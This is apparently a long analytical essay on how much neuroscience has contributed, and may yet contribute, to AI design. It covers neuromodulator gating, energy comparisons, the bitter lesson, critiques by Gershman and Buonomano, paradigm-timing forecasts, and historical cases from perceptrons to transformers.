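A doctor learns from each patient, but most AI systems learn nothing lasting from use. Developers compensate by letting models search documents, giving them room for millions of words of input, or occasionally training them further. *NeuroAI and Beyond* calls these methods workarounds, because searching a document doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, and further training can damage it.

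The proposed remedy begins with separate memory systems. The hippocampus learns fast, while the cortex slowly absorbs what the hippocampus replays during sleep and extracts what many events have in common. If a single network learns quickly, new experience overwrites old knowledge, but if it learns slowly, it misses things that happen only once.

Neuromodulators add control over when each system learns. These are chemicals, such as dopamine, that some neurons release across wide areas of the brain. Dopamine helps gate learning in the striatum and prefrontal cortex. Noradrenaline signals arousal and novelty, and tips the animal from using what it knows towards exploring. Acetylcholine affects when connections in the cortex and hippocampus can change. An engineer could imitate this very roughly by multiplying each circuit's learning rate by a gate:

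new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × gate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast memory with a learning rate of 0.8 and a slow one with a rate of 0.01. It has found a certain door open every day for months, so the estimated chance that the door is locked is 0 in both memories. One morning the door is locked, so the outcome is 1, and the surprise opens the gate fully, to 1. The estimate in the fast memory jumps to 0.8, and the robot takes another route that afternoon. The estimate in the slow memory rises only to 0.01, so it still mostly reflects the months when the door was open.

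That night the robot replays the event to its slow memory with the gate still open. After 50 replays the slow estimate is about 0.4. If the event seemed unimportant, the robot could skip the replays and let the memory fade. On an uneventful day the gate stays nearly shut and neither memory changes much. A robot with a single rate of 0.01 and no replay would need 69 locked mornings before it rated the door more likely locked than open. With a single rate of 0.8, its estimate would flip every time somebody forgot a key.

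The example assumes a gate that opens at the right moments, which is the hard part. Neuroscientists know a good deal about what each chemical does, but the paper acknowledges that the signals interact in ways "we are only beginning to understand". Dopamine signals also differ more between brain regions than they would if they all carried a single reward prediction error. Standard training software can already adjust the step size for each weight, but it usually does so based on the recent slopes of the loss, regardless of whether an event is novel or important. Neuroscience has identified a useful function, but an engineer who wanted a better gate today would have to invent much of the rule for it.

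Brittleness is the other half of this gap. A medical-imaging system trained at one hospital can do worse at another with different scanners, and it has no way to correct itself. The proposed remedy is layered control. When someone turns her head, a reflex steadies her gaze within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days, and the brainstem then runs the corrected version. A robot could similarly have fast lower layers with mathematically guaranteed limits and slower layers above them that learn. This proposal is more complete than the one for neuromodulators, partly because control engineers already have much of the mathematics.

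The paper also proposes that networks start with useful structure instead of random weights. It says that development gives the visual cortex edge detectors before any task-specific learning begins. Byrnes's theory gives the genome a much smaller part in what the cortex can do at birth, so the two brain-based forecasts imply different ways to initialize a network. Engineers already have a substitute for inborn structure, because they usually adapt a trained model to a new task instead of starting from random weights.

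The authors grant that the strongest models have become impressively robust within language. But those models still don't learn anything lasting during use. Of the three gaps, this one best supports the case for NeuroAI, because the brain plainly solves the problem and neuroscientists have at least an outline of how.

### Energy and data

*NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the electricity needed to train a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. On these figures, training the model takes about 14,000 times as much energy as running a brain for that long. Training energy has also grown since GPT-3, an early large language model, which the 2022 white paper put at a little over 1 gigawatt-hour.

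The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since many people can share one trained model. Training energy of 50 gigawatt-hours, spread over 100 million users, is half a kilowatt-hour each, enough to run a brain for about a day. Answering their questions takes additional energy.

The paper attributes the difference largely to how computers move and process information. Ordinary chips keep memory apart from processing, and moving data between the two takes far more energy than the arithmetic. The brain stores and computes in the same place. Its activity is also sparse, with few neurons active at any moment. A typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second, while a standard transformer uses billions of weights at every step. The proposed principle is "event-driven" computation, in which a circuit does nothing until a signal arrives. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 work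 this way, but they need algorithms written for them. The paper's goal is a supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt, which its own schedule places ten to twenty years away.

This gap in energy efficiency remains, but it is a poor guide to the design of transformative AI, because a wasteful system can still work and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Inefficiency with data could matter more. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while language models need much of the internet, and developers can buy more electricity more easily than they can find that much new data.

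### Which field helps the other first

David Sussillo, who co-wrote the white paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta's Reality Labs and has also held a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with him about the two fields. According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

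The first half of that is already happening. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) writes that advances in AI have helped neuroscientists build better atlases, tools and models of the brain. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the fields and found a growing but narrow connection. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. This matches the white paper's complaint, made four years earlier, about decades-old findings.

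Better tools won't necessarily produce principles that engineers can use. Neuroscientists can now train large models to predict how a brain will respond, but The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether such models will help them understand how brains work. An engineer can have an accurate prediction of a neuron's activity without knowing what the activity is for.

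The forecast also has a timing problem. The workshop authors expect researchers to test multiple memory systems and neuromodulator-like gates inside existing AI within about five years, which could be soon enough to influence transformative AI. They think it will take ten to twenty years to build agents that accumulate knowledge over years without deteriorating, and a working digital copy of the human brain. If transformative AI arrives sooner, those parts of the programme will come too late to shape it, unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience. The authors would say that their programme is insurance in case current methods stall, "in three years or in fifteen". That is a sensible argument for funding the research, but it is much weaker than a prediction that AI will need it.

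### Companies betting on the brain

Some investors have made the stronger bet. The largest recent one is on Flourish, a start-up whose founders include Thomas Reardon, the creator of Internet Explorer. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), it raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish plans to map real neurons and their connections in search of the brain's "core algorithm", an approach closer to Byrnes's than to most of NeuroAI. It promises a system called Cortex AI that would run on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop. As of that June, it had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions.

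The power target means little until Flourish also says what the system will be able to do, since a laptop can already run a small language model. The company's explanation of the energy gap is easier to test. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports Flourish's thesis that the gap comes from how AI models are structured, not from the hardware. If that is right, a better algorithm should save a lot of energy even on ordinary chips, and Flourish could demonstrate this without waiting for new hardware.

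Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* describes Liquid AI, a company co-founded by MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus to build AI inspired by the worm *C. elegans*. The worm controls complex movements with a brain about as wide as a human hair. Rus is among the researchers who hope that more brain-like AI will be leaner and nimbler. To show that the features taken from the worm help, the company would need to show that its models get worse when engineers remove them. Good sales would not be enough evidence.

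## The case that engineering and scale decide the architecture

Other researchers expect neuroscience to have little influence on the design of transformative AI. They think engineers will keep whichever design gets the best results from the available computing power, whether or not it resembles a brain. The case rests on three independent arguments, based on the history of AI, the way scientists interpret data, and the differences between chips and neurons.

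### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He attributed this mainly to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. In his account, researchers planning a project tend to treat the amount of computation they have as fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what people already know about the task. This helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake theirs.

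Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants that used built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Early vision researchers programmed their systems to look for edges or cylinders, while modern networks learn what to look for. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and let the machine make the discoveries.

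Sutton's examples may not count against brain-like designs. The researchers whose methods lost had written their own knowledge of a subject into a program. He describes their mistake as building in "how we think we think", which is introspection, not neuroscience. A learning rule copied from the cortex would contain no knowledge of chess or phonemes. Replying to a reader who raised the bitter lesson, Byrnes similarly says that brain-like AGI would itself be a general learning method that makes use of computation, and that Sutton never claimed all learning algorithms are equally good or that researchers have already found them all. Sutton's vision example even slightly supports brain-like designs, because the winning networks kept convolution, which entered AI through a model of the visual cortex.

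The lesson does count against some narrower proposals. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests starting networks with useful structure such as edge detectors, and Sutton expects that kind of head start to help in the short term and get in the way later. The lesson applies less clearly to Byrnes's steering subsystem. Most of its many specific rules, though they resemble what Sutton warns against, would set goals, which every reinforcement learner has to get from somewhere. An innate face detector contains knowledge about faces, so the lesson applies to it more directly.

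It also gives a reason to doubt Byrnes's forecast that one gaming GPU would be enough. Even if he is right about that minimum, a general algorithm that works on one GPU would presumably work better on 100,000, and companies that own that many would have the advantage.

Sutton's research is further evidence that he does not oppose new learning algorithms. In 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants "fundamentally new ideas". The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, as a brain does.

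Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is also fairly close to what Byrnes thinks the brain does. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as model-based reinforcement learning in which every component keeps learning, each weight has its own learned step size, and the system continually creates new abstractions. But Sutton calls animal learning a source of inspiration, not a constraint, in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. If OaK works, its resemblance to the brain will be closer to convergence than to copying.

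In the same interview, Sutton restates the lesson. "You need fancy algorithms," he says, as long as they improve with more computation instead of more human input. He considers language models a positive example because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but also a negative one because they depend on human text, and the internet is finite. Developers hope to get past that limit with synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. When the interviewer objects that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replies that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators by hand, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

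This makes the bitter lesson a poor guide to whether language models will be the basis of transformative AI, since its author can classify them either way. His separate claim that generative AI is incapable of real discovery, which The Decoder also reports, is hard to reconcile with the open problems in mathematics that language models have solved. The lesson is more useful for ruling out designs, because it suggests that the winning one will keep improving with more computation. A brain-like learner could meet that condition as well as any other design.

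### The innocent eye

Gershman questions whether anyone can get a design principle out of brain data. Most AI researchers who look to the brain say they want its computational principles, not its anatomy or biochemistry. Gershman argues that no "innocent eye" can simply look at measurements and see a principle in them. Software that searches the data for patterns doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what kind of pattern to look for and then interpret the result.

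For example, dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives unexpected juice. Someone who already knows temporal-difference learning can recognise this burst as a reward prediction error, but someone with no theory of learning would see only a response to juice.

Gershman argues that neuroscientists have usually taken their theories from other fields rather than developing the mathematics by studying neurons. Claude Shannon's information theory led to the idea that sensory neurons encode the world efficiently. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, shaped models of vision. Physicists' methods for describing large numbers of particles led to models of memory, and statistical decision theory led to models of how people judge what they see.

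Gershman considers loose inspiration from the brain a nearly empty notion, which is a problem even if enthusiasts claim only that and don't expect to find an algorithm by examining brain tissue. His view follows from the same argument. The brain has thousands of features, so an engineer needs a theory to decide which ones to copy, and most of the guidance comes from that theory.

He seems right that theory has to come first, but brain data can still be useful afterwards. An engineer who knows reinforcement learning can take the fruit fly's 20 or so kinds of dopamine neuron as a hint to try many training signals instead of one, and would not have got that number from theory alone. Byrnes works in roughly this way, taking ideas from machine learning and searching the neuroscience literature for circuits that fit them.

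The argument is much more damaging to Flourish's plan to find the brain's core algorithm by mapping neurons. Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, draws a comparison with ChatGPT in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. ChatGPT's developers have a perfect map of its connections and weights, but this has not given them an immediate or deep understanding of how it works. Buonomano adds that such a map can still be useful, but Flourish will need a theory as well.

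Gershman thinks the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, and engineers are paid to solve problems rather than explain the brain. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, he told its directors that if they wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit their computing power to the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't. The brain evolved within that limit, and engineers who can use far more power have much less reason to arrive at the same design.

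### Chips can do what neurons can't

Buonomano himself expects AI to grow independent of neuroscience, as computer science did, because digital computers allow a far richer range of mathematical operations than networks of neurons do. John von Neumann's 49-page report of 1945, which outlined the design of the modern digital computer, cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper on nerve cells, but computer science soon developed separately from neuroscience.

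Buonomano's main example is the transformer. Most operations in a neural network multiply the activity of some units by stored weights, much as a synapse scales the signal that crosses it. Attention also multiplies activities by other activities, which is awkward to do with neurons but easy on a chip. A decade ago, many researchers expected recurrent networks to dominate because, like the brain, they carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Transformers replaced them even though they do not track the passage of time. ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program to time the delay. Some engineers have since returned to recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy, but Buonomano points out that the new versions often rely on operations with no clear parallel in the brain either.

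This is good evidence that engineers can do without the brain's operations, but much weaker evidence that they do better without them. Digital computers can also imitate neurons, so their wider range of designs includes brain-like ones. And the hardware argument is mostly about the arithmetic inside a network, while Byrnes's forecast is about larger parts, such as a learner, a critic and a set of innate drives. Engineers could build all of these out of operations that no neuron performs. The hardware argument is therefore a better reason to doubt projects that copy spikes and synapses than to doubt Byrnes's forecast.

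Buonomano is fairly cautious about his prediction. In *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he says that AI may need neuroscience to reach the next level, though he suspects it doesn't. He also limits the prediction to AI that runs on digital computers. If companies moved to neuromorphic chips, the most efficient operations would be much more like those of neurons, and the same reasoning would favour more brain-like designs.

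### When a new paradigm would arrive

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that even if language models are not the final design, this may not matter much for forecasting AGI. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) addresses people who believe that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses "paradigm" to mean a basic approach to building AI, such as deep learning or the language model. He doesn't formally define AGI but counts the human brain as an example.

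Alexander argues that new paradigms start when old ones stop producing gains. As long as language models keep improving with more computation, the leading companies don't need a replacement and won't risk money on one. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress resumes where it left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

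Investors and researchers haven't waited for a stall. Sutton, LeCun and Flourish's founders all started companies to pursue alternatives while language models were still improving. Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver, a former student of Sutton's and one of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers, had left to found a lab called Ineffable Intelligence. These ventures don't refute Alexander's claim, which is about the leading companies, and they would give those companies more proposals to choose from if progress stalled. His estimate of a few months of confusion is harder to believe. Backpropagation was widely known by 1986, yet he dates modern deep learning to 2010. He could reply that deep learning mainly lacked computing power, which companies now have, but nobody knows whether the same is true of today's alternatives.

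He also estimates how long a new paradigm might take, using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer was nine years old in 2026 and modern deep learning was sixteen. For a paradigm of age *a*, the version of the law that matches his figures is:

chance of waiting longer than *t* years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *a* gives one half, so the median wait is nine years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. For the 25th percentile, the chance of waiting longer has to be three quarters:

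*a* / (*a* + *t*) = 3/4, so 4*a* = 3*a* + 3*t*, and *t* = *a*/3

That is 3 years for the transformer and 5⅓ for deep learning, which Alexander rounds to 5. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should expect a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years. The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 3*a*, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning.

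Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how such a formula can arise. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year, but that chance is unknown, and every value from zero to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year without a breakthrough makes the high values less plausible, so the expected wait grows even though the actual chance hasn't changed. Over long periods, the probability of going *T* years without a breakthrough becomes proportional to 1/*T*. Dividing the probability for *a* + *t* years by the probability for *a* years gives *a*/(*a* + *t*).

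The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of prediction famous. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In a follow-up to that paper, the physicist Caves (2008) showed that Gott's rule is justified only when nobody can identify any relevant time scale. Caves had earlier collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six oldest, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, but Gott declined. Caves would have won all six bets.

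In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a default for "true ignorance", and admits he doesn't know what the distribution behind it would mean for AI. But people know quite a lot about AI research, even though it is hard to predict. In response to the worry that the easy discoveries have already been made, Alexander says that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. If that is true, the field has a time scale and Lindy's law is the wrong formula. The law also gives strange results for young paradigms. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have put the chance of an equally important successor by 2026 at 89%.

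A cruder method is to count past advances. After the first neural networks of the 1950s, Alexander's list has three of roughly this size, in 1967, 2010 and 2017, or about one every 23 years. If the chance is the same every year, the 25th percentile for the next one is 23 × ln(4/3), or a little under seven years. Three events are too few for a reliable rate, and the field has many more researchers than it had in 1967, so the true figure could easily be lower. Both methods make a new paradigm within a decade a serious possibility, so Alexander's broader point holds, but his figure of three years depends heavily on the formula.

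His two arguments are also in tension. If companies adopt a new paradigm only when language models stop improving, its arrival depends on when that happens, and the transformer's age is weak evidence about the timing. Caves recommends observing a process as it unfolds rather than relying on its age. For AI, that means checking whether each large increase in computing power still improves language models.

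## Which brain-derived ideas contributed to working AI

People who expect future AI to borrow from the brain usually start by listing past borrowings. Etter writes that most breakthroughs in AI took some inspiration from the brain, while Gershman examined several of the same cases and found the inspiration loose. Both could be right, because neuroscience has often supplied one part of a method while engineers supplied the part that made it practical. The four tests for credit (timing, specificity, causation and continued use) help to separate these contributions.

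### Artificial neurons

Physiologists in the 1940s already knew that a neuron either fires or stays silent. McCulloch and Pitts built on this by treating each firing as "a corresponding assertion of a simple proposition" (quoted in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, 2020). A neuron computes "and" if it fires only when both of its inputs fire, and "or" if it fires when either input does. According to neuro4ml, their main result was that such networks can compute exactly the functions of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

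These networks did not learn. Rosenblatt thought strict logic was too rigid for a brain that is noisy and partly wired at random, so his perceptron used motors to adjust its connections. In the simplified textbook version, a perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. If it did not fire when it should have, it adds each input to the matching weight. If it fired when it should not have, it subtracts each input instead. Rosenblatt showed that with enough training examples, his machine would do about as well on new examples of the same kind as on the old ones.

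In the 1960s Marvin Minsky pointed out how little a single layer of these neurons can do. One famous problem is "exclusive or", in which a neuron should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the neuron fires whenever its total is above zero, its weights and bias have to meet four conditions:

- Neither input on, so it stays silent: b ≤ 0
- Only the first input on, so it fires: w₁ + b > 0
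- Only the second input on, so it fires: w₂ + b > 0
- Both inputs on, so it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so it must be positive too. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Two layers can solve the problem, with one neuron for "or", another for "and", and an output neuron that fires when the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky knew this, but he thought networks with several layers would be too hard to train.

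Backpropagation proved him mostly wrong, and it did not come from neuroscience. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the underlying mathematics to control theory around 1960, when engineers were working out how to steer a system towards a goal. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis was apparently the first to describe the efficient method explicitly, and it did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the method to them in 1981, and others reinvented it before Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986.

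To use backpropagation, engineers also had to abandon the all-or-nothing firing of real neurons, which was McCulloch and Pitts's starting point. An all-or-nothing neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so backpropagation cannot determine which way to adjust the weight. Engineers replaced the jump with functions that change gradually over at least part of their range.

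A reduced form of the artificial neuron still passes the tests. Engineers kept the weighted sum and the adjustable connections, which came from the study of brains, were specific enough to build, and are used in every large language model. Engineers dropped the all-or-nothing firing, as well as the feedback connections and changes over time that Rosenblatt had included in his original design. The causal test is harder to apply here than in the other cases because there is no successful version of deep learning without adjustable connections for comparison.

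### Convolutional networks

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. Each cell responded only to light in a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. A simple cell typically preferred a bar at one angle in one place, while a complex cell preferred a particular angle but tolerated small shifts in position. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes Hubel and Wiesel's explanation that each complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

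Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron. A layer of simple units checks every position in the image for a pattern. Each unit in the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring simple units did, so the network can still recognise a shape that has moved a little. Later layers repeat the process with larger and more complicated patterns. Fukushima trained the network with his own learning rule, which did not need labelled images. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained essentially the same structure with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

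By then Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings were thirty years old. Zador and colleagues suggest that the delay may be due to a shortage of people trained in both fields. Slow computers are at least as good an explanation, since convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision only in the 2010s, when researchers had much more computing power and far larger image collections.

Weight sharing is the more serious reason to doubt how much credit neuroscience deserves. Each unit in a convolutional layer multiplies a small patch of the image by a grid of weights called a filter. The network uses the same filter at every position, as if the cells across the visual field were exact copies of one another. Gershman objects that Hubel and Wiesel's original recordings contradict this assumption. The receptive fields they measured ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle and varied in shape,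 and many were lopsided. In 1974 they also showed that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. Gershman argues that the assumption, though unrealistic, mattered greatly in practice because it left the network with far fewer weights to learn.

For example, a 5-by-5-pixel filter fits into a 32-by-32-pixel image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so the layer has 784 outputs. If every position had its own weights, as the recordings would suggest, the layer would need 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights, but sharing one set of weights across all positions reduces this to 25. Each shared weight is also trained on 784 patches of every image instead of one, so the network needs fewer training images.

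*Learning in the Machine* (2019) qualifies this argument by pointing out that local connections reduce the number of weights at least as much as sharing does. In the example, this is true if one counts the weights removed, but not if one compares the factors by which each method reduces them. Connecting each of the 784 outputs to all 1,024 pixels would require 802,816 weights. Local connections remove 783,216 of these, and sharing removes another 19,575. But local connections divide the total by about 41, while sharing divides the remaining 19,600 by 784. Both savings are large, and the local connections did come from neuroscience.

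Neuroscience may also deserve a little credit for weight-sharing. *Learning in the Machine* calls Hubel and Wiesel's work "the inception of weight-sharing", and similar detectors recur across the visual cortex, which could have suggested repeating a single detector. Engineers simplified this by making the detectors exact copies.

Later work supports Gershman's view that this simplification matters. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) tested a network that gave each position its own weights, as in the brain. Performance improved by a large margin when the network also had a sleep-like phase in which neurons exchanged information about their weights through sideways connections. This exchange brought the neurons closer to being copies of one another, which is what engineers had assumed from the start.

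Convolutional networks are still the best example of neuroscience contributing to AI. Fukushima took a specific design from the earlier recordings, and engineers still use the local, layered structure that he copied. But part of the networks' success came from a feature that the recordings contradicted, which is a reason not to copy biological detail for its own sake.

### Temporal-difference learning

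Reinforcement learning began in animal psychology. In 1898 Edward Thorndike shut animals in cages with latches of varying difficulty and timed their escapes over repeated trials. His graphs closely resemble the training curves of a modern AI system. In 1948 Alan Turing described a learning machine that he presented as a model of the cortex. When it had no rule for a situation, it tried something at random. A "pleasure" signal made its tentative rules permanent, and a "pain" signal cancelled them. For several decades afterwards, computer scientists and specialists in optimal control did most of the mathematical work on reinforcement learning.

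Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning calculates the reward prediction error as follows:

error = reward + discount × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the error to its estimate for the current situation, and the learning rate sets that fraction.

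Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a monkey gets a drop of juice, worth 1, shortly afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing of value follows the juice. At first the light has a value of 0, so when the juice arrives the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1, so the juice produces almost no error.

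By then the light itself produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, because the monkey expects nothing just before the light comes on. If no juice follows the light, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to associate a signal with juice. Before training, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired in a burst at the signal instead, and fell briefly silent if no juice came. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these results with temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that was already about a decade old. This is one of the best matches found between an algorithm and the brain.

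Any credit for inspiring the algorithm therefore belongs mostly to psychology, though Gershman doubts that psychology inspired it either. Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on animal conditioning and their 1990 chapter drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. If the animal data had been a powerful inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. In his account, they found it by slowly clarifying the problem a learner has to solve.

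Gershman's comparison shows that the data were not enough, but they may still have helped. Psychologists had long known that animals will work for a signal that only predicts food, which they call secondary reinforcement. In the algorithm, the term "discount × value of the next situation" likewise lets a predictor of reward act as a reward. The algorithm therefore took a fairly specific idea from psychology and almost nothing from recordings of neurons.

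Temporal-difference learning remains in wide use, but a system can learn from rewards without computing a temporal-difference error. Language models trained with reinforcement learning therefore do not necessarily depend on temporal-difference learning.

### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It combined a convolutional network with Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each possible action. The combination tended to be unstable. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to one situation and lose what it had learned about others.

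DeepMind's researchers used experience replay to deal with this. At each step, the system stored the current screen, its action, any reward and the next screen. It kept the latest million records. To learn, it drew 32 at random, calculated the errors and adjusted its weights. A batch could therefore mix the opening of one game with the end of another, and the system could use each experience many times.

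In Breakout, a game where the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball, the system scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without it. Replay passes the causal test more clearly than most of the other ideas here.

Experience replay's connection to the hippocampus is weaker. DeepMind's researchers called replay biologically inspired, and Hassabis and colleagues link it to theories in which the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex. Such theories go back at least to David Marr in 1971. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s as a way to get more use out of each experience. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their influential recordings, in which cells in the hippocampi of sleeping rats repeated patterns from the day, in 1994. The hippocampus also often replays events in sequence, whereas DeepMind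 designed its system to shuffle them.

Neuroscience may have helped indirectly, by making DeepMind more likely to adopt an existing engineering technique. According to neuro4ml, Demis Hassabis worked with Dayan at University College London in 2009, the year before he founded DeepMind. A founder who knew the research on the hippocampus had a reason to take the technique seriously. If that influenced the choice, neuroscience deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much, because the instability alone might have led other engineers to the same technique.

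### Dropout

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. People who call it brain-inspired disagree about what inspired it. Hassabis and colleagues cite the randomness of neural firing, while Buonomano, in The Transmitter, cites synaptic failure. Zador and colleagues note that some synapses transmit only one message in ten.

Hinton's team gave another biological motivation, sexual reproduction, in their 2014 paper on dropout. A gene that has to work with new partners in each generation can't rely on one fixed combination. Similarly, a unit that can't rely on particular neighbours has to learn something useful in many combinations. This motivation comes from a theory about evolution rather than the brain.

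Other techniques have the same problem, including max pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Buonomano connects it with lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, while neuro4ml compares pooling with Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. When knowledgeable people can match one technique to several parts of biology, the biology probably wasn't specific enough to produce the technique.

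Dropout improved many networks, especially those with little training data. It is less important now, and developers of large language models often leave it out of the first stage of training, when a model sees most of its text only once or a few times and has little opportunity to memorise it.

### Attention and the transformer

Attention became prominent in machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a network that drew on the most relevant words of the original sentence to choose each word of the translation. Their network still processed the words in order, as recurrent networks do. In 2017 a team mostly at Google removed the recurrence, built a network around attention and called it the transformer.

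A transformer starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turning each token into a list of numbers. It then calculates three new lists for each token, using weights that it learned in training. The "query" represents what kind of information to look for, the "key" represents what kind of information the token offers, and the "value" contains the information itself. Attention then works in three steps:

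1. Compare the query of one token with the key of each available token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the lists' length keeps these scores from getting too large.
2. Turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each share is e raised to the power of that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the scores.
3. Multiply each value by its share and add them together.

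In "The cup hit the shelf and it broke", suppose that the query for "it" scores 2 against "cup", 1 against "shelf" and 0 against "hit", and ignore the other words. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new list for "it" therefore contains mostly information about the cup. A layer of ordinary artificial neurons then processes each token separately. The network repeats both operations dozens of times, with different weights each time, before it predicts the next token. It then adds that token to the text and starts again.

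Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired the transformer's attention mechanism, but Buonomano thinks the mechanism only sounds biological. To most cognitive neuroscientists, attention means favouring some information over the rest because of what a person expects or wants. In a transformer, it means calculating how strongly each pair of words is related. Both give more weight to what is relevant, but that general idea doesn't specify the use of queries, keys or exponentials.

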